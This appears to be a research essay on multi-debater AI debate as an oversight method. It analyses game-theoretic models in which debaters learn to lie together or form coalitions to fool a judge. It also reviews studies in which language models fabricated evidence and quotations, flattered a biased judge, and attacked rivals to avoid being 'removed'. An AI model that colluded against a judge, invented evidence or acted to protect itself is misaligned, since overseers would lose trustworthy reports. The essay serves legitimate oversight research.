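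In Odd One Out, greedy learning hurts Alice and Bob. They could get 3/8 each by independently picking heads three quarters of the time, or 1/2 each by taking turns to pick tails. But if Bob picks heads with probability y, Alice expects y from tails and only y/3 from heads, and the same is true for Bob with the roles swapped. Both therefore learn to pick tails, and Carol wins the whole prize. Small differences in the two learners' starting points or learning rates can lead to very different paths.

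These results are only partly reassuring for debate. Matching is equivalent to a yes-or-no debate under the single-prize rule with a judge who always sides with the majority. If Carol always lies, Alice and Bob could beat her by both telling the truth, but they learn to lie with her instead. Agents that fail to form harmful alliances may fail to form honest ones for the same reason.

### Why separate learners drift apart

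When all three players of Odd One Out learn, the fair-coin equilibrium is unstable. One player's strategy approaches always picking heads, another's approaches always picking tails, and the third's ends up close to one of these two strategies.

The yes-or-no model has a similar instability. With three debaters, the single-prize rule and a judge who is right 60% of the time, each debater is honest 80% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. If Alice becomes slightly more honest, Bob and Carol do better by lying more often, which gives Alice a reason to be even more honest. Any difference between Bob and Carol grows in the same way. If each debater gradually shifts towards whatever does better, they will almost always end up with two honest debaters and one who always lies. The final answer is then correct only 60% of the time, compared with 80% in the symmetric equilibrium.

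If the debaters share weights and nothing distinguishes their roles, they all follow the same strategy. Lying gets more reward than honesty only when that strategy is honest more than 80% of the time, so training settles at the symmetric equilibrium of 80% honesty. Under the pairwise rule, training leads to complete honesty whether or not the debaters share weights, because the advantage of honesty doesn't depend on what the other debaters do.

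### Gifting and contracts

Hughes and colleagues found a similar dilemma in a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. After 15 turns, whoever has the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it.

If everyone discards, nobody has any chips left, and each player gets 1/3 of the prize. If Alice and Bob give each other chips, they can share the prize and leave Carol with nothing. But each would rather receive chips than give them. Because a gift only helps a rival, everyone always discarding is an equilibrium from any point in the game.

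Three neural networks that learned independently soon stopped giving chips, and their games ended in three-way draws. When the researchers replaced one network with a program that copied the moves of another, the copied network learned to give the program chips, and the two shared the prize. The network could therefore learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, which the other learning networks had not become.

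The researchers then let agents make contracts. At each step, an agent could name a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two agents' offers matched, they had to carry out the deal. When only two of the three agents could make contracts, they shut out the third and got a reward of 1/2 each. When all three could, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated. In 50 test games, players who signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

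In a softer version, agents could break a contract but lost 1 if they hadn't made the promised move within six steps. Early in training, agents move almost at random and often break their promises, so they would have learned to avoid contracts. The researchers prevented this by sometimes pushing agents to sign randomly chosen contracts. The agents first made deals to discard and later learned to make deals to exchange chips. They gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts, probably because some still broke their promises.

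These results suggest that debaters trained separately may fail to form a coalition even when it would benefit them. But any means of commitment can make coalitions possible again, and debaters could have several. They might propose a deal in their arguments, punish a partner in a later debate, or rely on a copy of themselves to reason as they do. In Gifting, a copying program was enough to make coalitions possible, even without contracts.

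The independent learners' failure is also weak evidence about language models. Those agents began with no knowledge of how to cooperate, while language models are trained on many descriptions of people trading favours. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested debate between two language models, acknowledges that its design assumes faithful opponents and that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

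### Poker and Diplomacy

The best-known successes of learning with more than two players come from poker and the board game Diplomacy. Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, in which the program plays against copies of itself and, at each decision, shifts towards the options that would have done better. Like other no-regret methods, the method is not guaranteed in general to reach a Nash equilibrium with three players.

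Ganzfried and colleagues report that in earlier work the method came close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but not in Leduc poker, a larger game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. In a 2010 study of three-player Leduc, a player could gain 0.130 by changing strategy. MacQueen and Wright got much closer to an equilibrium, with a possible gain of at most 0.017, or 0.013 with a newer version of the method. Three-player Leduc is therefore less difficult than the earlier result suggested.

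In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em after learning by self-play, though it had no guarantee of playing well against new opponents. Its success shows that self-play can work with many players, but poker offers little room for alliances. Playing poker well also means winning chips, whereas a debater can win the judge's prize without being right.

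Diplomacy is closer to debate because its seven players can gain by making alliances and then breaking them. MacQueen and Wright cite DORA, a program that learned a version of the game without messages by self-play. It did well against copies of itself but badly against agents that played like people. Later programs stayed closer to human strategies. In 2022, Meta's Cicero combined strategic planning with a language model and played at a human level while negotiating in ordinary language. Agents can therefore learn to negotiate in a competitive game with many players, although Cicero learned partly from records of human play.

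### Guarantees against unfamiliar opponents

MacQueen and Wright looked for games in which self-play produces strategies that still perform well against new opponents. They define a strategy's vulnerability as the most a player using it could lose, relative to their equilibrium payoff, if the other players changed their strategies without sharing a source of randomness.

Even in polymatrix games, a player can be vulnerable to others who change their strategies together. In one example, Alice can relax or defend, while Bob and Carol can each attack Alice or each other. A successful attack transfers an amount β from the victim to the attacker. Alice relaxing while Bob and Carol attack each other is an equilibrium, because neither Bob nor Carol can switch to attacking Alice without being exposed to the other. But if both switch, Alice loses 2β.

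The danger arises because Bob would want to attack Alice if their contest were the only one he was in. MacQueen and Wright measure this with a number γ, the most that any player could gain by changing strategy in one of its pairwise contests alone. A second number, δ, is the largest difference between any player's payoff in the actual game and in the closest polymatrix game with a fixed total. If the conditions on γ hold for all the approximate equilibria of that closest game, a player's vulnerability with n players is at most

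(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

For the strategies that self-play found in three-player Leduc poker, γ averaged 0.004 and δ averaged 0.009, which limits the loss to about 0.026. This limit was on average two and a half times the largest loss that MacQueen and Wright measured when they mixed players from different runs. They tested only opponents trained in the same way, so a different kind of opponent could cause larger losses.

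For the yes-or-no model with the pairwise rule and q above 1/2, both numbers are zero, so an honest debater can't do worse than in equilibrium. For the single-prize rule with three debaters and a judge who is right 60% of the time, δ is 1/8. The limit is then at least 1/4 of the prize, most of the 1/3 each debater would get from an equal split. The method gives debaters little protection in this case, though this doesn't prove they would lose that much.

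In *Securing Equal Share*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) set agents the lower target of getting at least 1/n of the total, on average, in a symmetric game with n players. Even this is impossible in some games unless two conditions hold.

- All the opponents must use the same strategy. In Odd One Out, one opponent can pick heads and the other tails, which leaves the agent with nothing.
- The opponents must not adapt too quickly. In Matching, two opponents who know an agent's strategy can both pick whichever side the agent is less likely to pick. The agent then gets nothing at least half the time.

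When both conditions hold, the agent could get an equal share by copying its opponents' strategy, so some option must do at least as well. A no-regret learner will approach an equal share if the opponents' strategy is fixed. If the opponents change their strategy slowly, the agent needs a method that tracks the best option as it changes. If they change it somewhat faster, the agent may do better to copy what one of them did in the previous round.

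These conditions are plausible when an agent meets random opponents from a large population. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an agent's expected payoff against n − 1 randomly chosen members of a population of N differs by at most 2(n − 2)²/N from its expected payoff against copies of the population's average member. With three players and a population of 1,000, the difference is at most 0.002. A designer could train debaters in such a population, but the guarantee would not protect a debater from two others that coordinate against it.

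Ge and colleagues tested their method on Matching, which they call "majority vote", with rescaled payoffs. Each opponent picked heads 49% of the time and tails 51%, so always picking tails earns about 0.01 more than an equal share, and always picking heads earns about 0.01 less. Their method learned to pick tails in all 100 runs. Methods based on earlier self-play systems settled on heads in 42% to 52% of runs, even when they started from the opponents' strategy. In another game with 30 players, self-play always settled on a losing strategy. But opponents who set out to exploit the learned strategies could beat all of them, including those learned by Ge and colleagues' method.

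An equal share also does not show that an agent is honest. If a judge always sides with the majority, the agent secures its share by giving whichever answer its rivals give slightly more often, whether or not that answer is true.

### Language models told to compete

Researchers now train language models through self-play on competitive games. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains them on zero-sum text games, and *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes a similar project, MARSHAL, which uses tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. In games like these, the rules determine the result, so the players have no judge to mislead.

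*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) reports the closest experiment to a zero-sum debate with many debaters. Groups of four or ten leading models from different companies discussed a question over several rounds. Each model was told that the discussion was a zero-sum game with only one winner, and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". For comparison, four models held the same discussions without these instructions. In some of the competitive discussions, a separate model acted as a fair judge and commented on each proposal after every round.

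The models answered hard search questions, and the researchers scored the answers for accuracy. They also proposed research on open-ended questions and wrote persuasive essays, which the researchers scored by how many claims agreed with evidence found online.

| Group | Search questions | Research proposals | Persuasive essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, no competition | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
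| Four models, one winner | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Four models, one winner, fair judge | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Ten models, one winner | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Ten models, one winner, fair judge | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Competition halved the essays' factual scores and reduced those of the research proposals even more. The models exaggerated their own contributions, used alarming language and attacked one another. A fair judge reduced this behaviour and improved the factual scores, but accuracy on the search questions fell. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments discouraged the guessing that such questions require. A judge that favoured particular models regardless of their answers encouraged flattery instead.

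In some discussions, the models also judged one another by voting for the worst proposal. As the group removed more members over the rounds, the models increasingly criticised rivals to protect themselves. Peer voting still led to less competitive behaviour overall than having no feedback.

These results show that capable models can respond badly to competitive instructions, but they are weak evidence about competitive training. Ma and colleagues did not train the models, so no reward reinforced successful behavior. The instructions combined competition with a threat of removal, so the threat may have caused some of the effects. The researchers also didn't report how often the winning answer was correct, which matters most in a debate. The comparison between four and ten models is also hard to interpret, because the larger group included different models and was not tested without competition.

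### Competitive and collaborative debate

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of instructing two debaters to look for errors in another model's work. Competitive debaters defended opposite verdicts before a judge. Consensus-seeking debaters tried to agree. Collaborative debaters told the judge what the other debater had missed, conceded correct points and supported their claims with quotations that a program checked.

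In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini debated Llama 3.1 and also judged in the methods that used a judge. The scores below are averages over ten runs on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives extra weight to finding every error.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 81.0 |
| Collaborative debate | 83.5 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 82.1 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 |

Competitive debaters invented evidence and sounded overconfident, and longer debates made their results worse. Their average score varied by almost 23 points depending on which model judged, compared with 0.03 points for collaborative debate. Consensus-seeking debaters often repeated each other, and a strong model sometimes gave up a correct answer to agree with a weaker one.

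Part of the gap arose because collaborative debaters skipped the debate if they already agreed, while competitive debaters argued about every case. Letting competitive debaters skip it too improved their scores, but they still did worse than collaborative debaters with every pair of models tested. When GPT-4o-mini worked with a much weaker partner, even collaborative debate scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini alone.

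Chen, Niu and colleagues also prove that competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the messages give the judge no information, while collaborative debate never leaves the judge worse off. The first result assumes that the judge can't check what the debaters say. The second assumes that each debater wants to give the judge as much information about the truth as possible, which a designer who doesn't know the truth can't reward directly. The models in the experiment were only asked to collaborate, so it doesn't show what they would do after training on a reward that they could raise together by fooling the judge.

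Training can also teach competitive debaters to mislead. With a weakened judge, one critic that Kenton and colleagues trained often invented quotations from its opponent instead of criticising the mathematics. But adding a second round, in which the first debater could reply, raised the weakened judge's accuracy nearly to that of a stronger judge who heard only one round.

Many other studies use "multi-agent debate" to mean a cooperative process in which several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers, often choosing the final answer by majority vote. Elasky and colleagues distinguish this from debate before a judge, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) notes that it is sometimes called "multi-agent deliberation". The models in these studies don't compete for a fixed reward, so their results don't show how three debaters would behave under the single-prize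 rule or the pairwise rule.

No published study appears to have trained three or more debaters on a zero-sum reward from a judge. A simple first experiment would test the yes-or-no model by having three debaters with separate weights answer questions before a judge who is right 60% of the time. If the model is accurate, training should make all three honest under the pairwise rule but leave one lying under the single-prize rule. If debaters that share weights behaved differently, that would be further evidence for the model.
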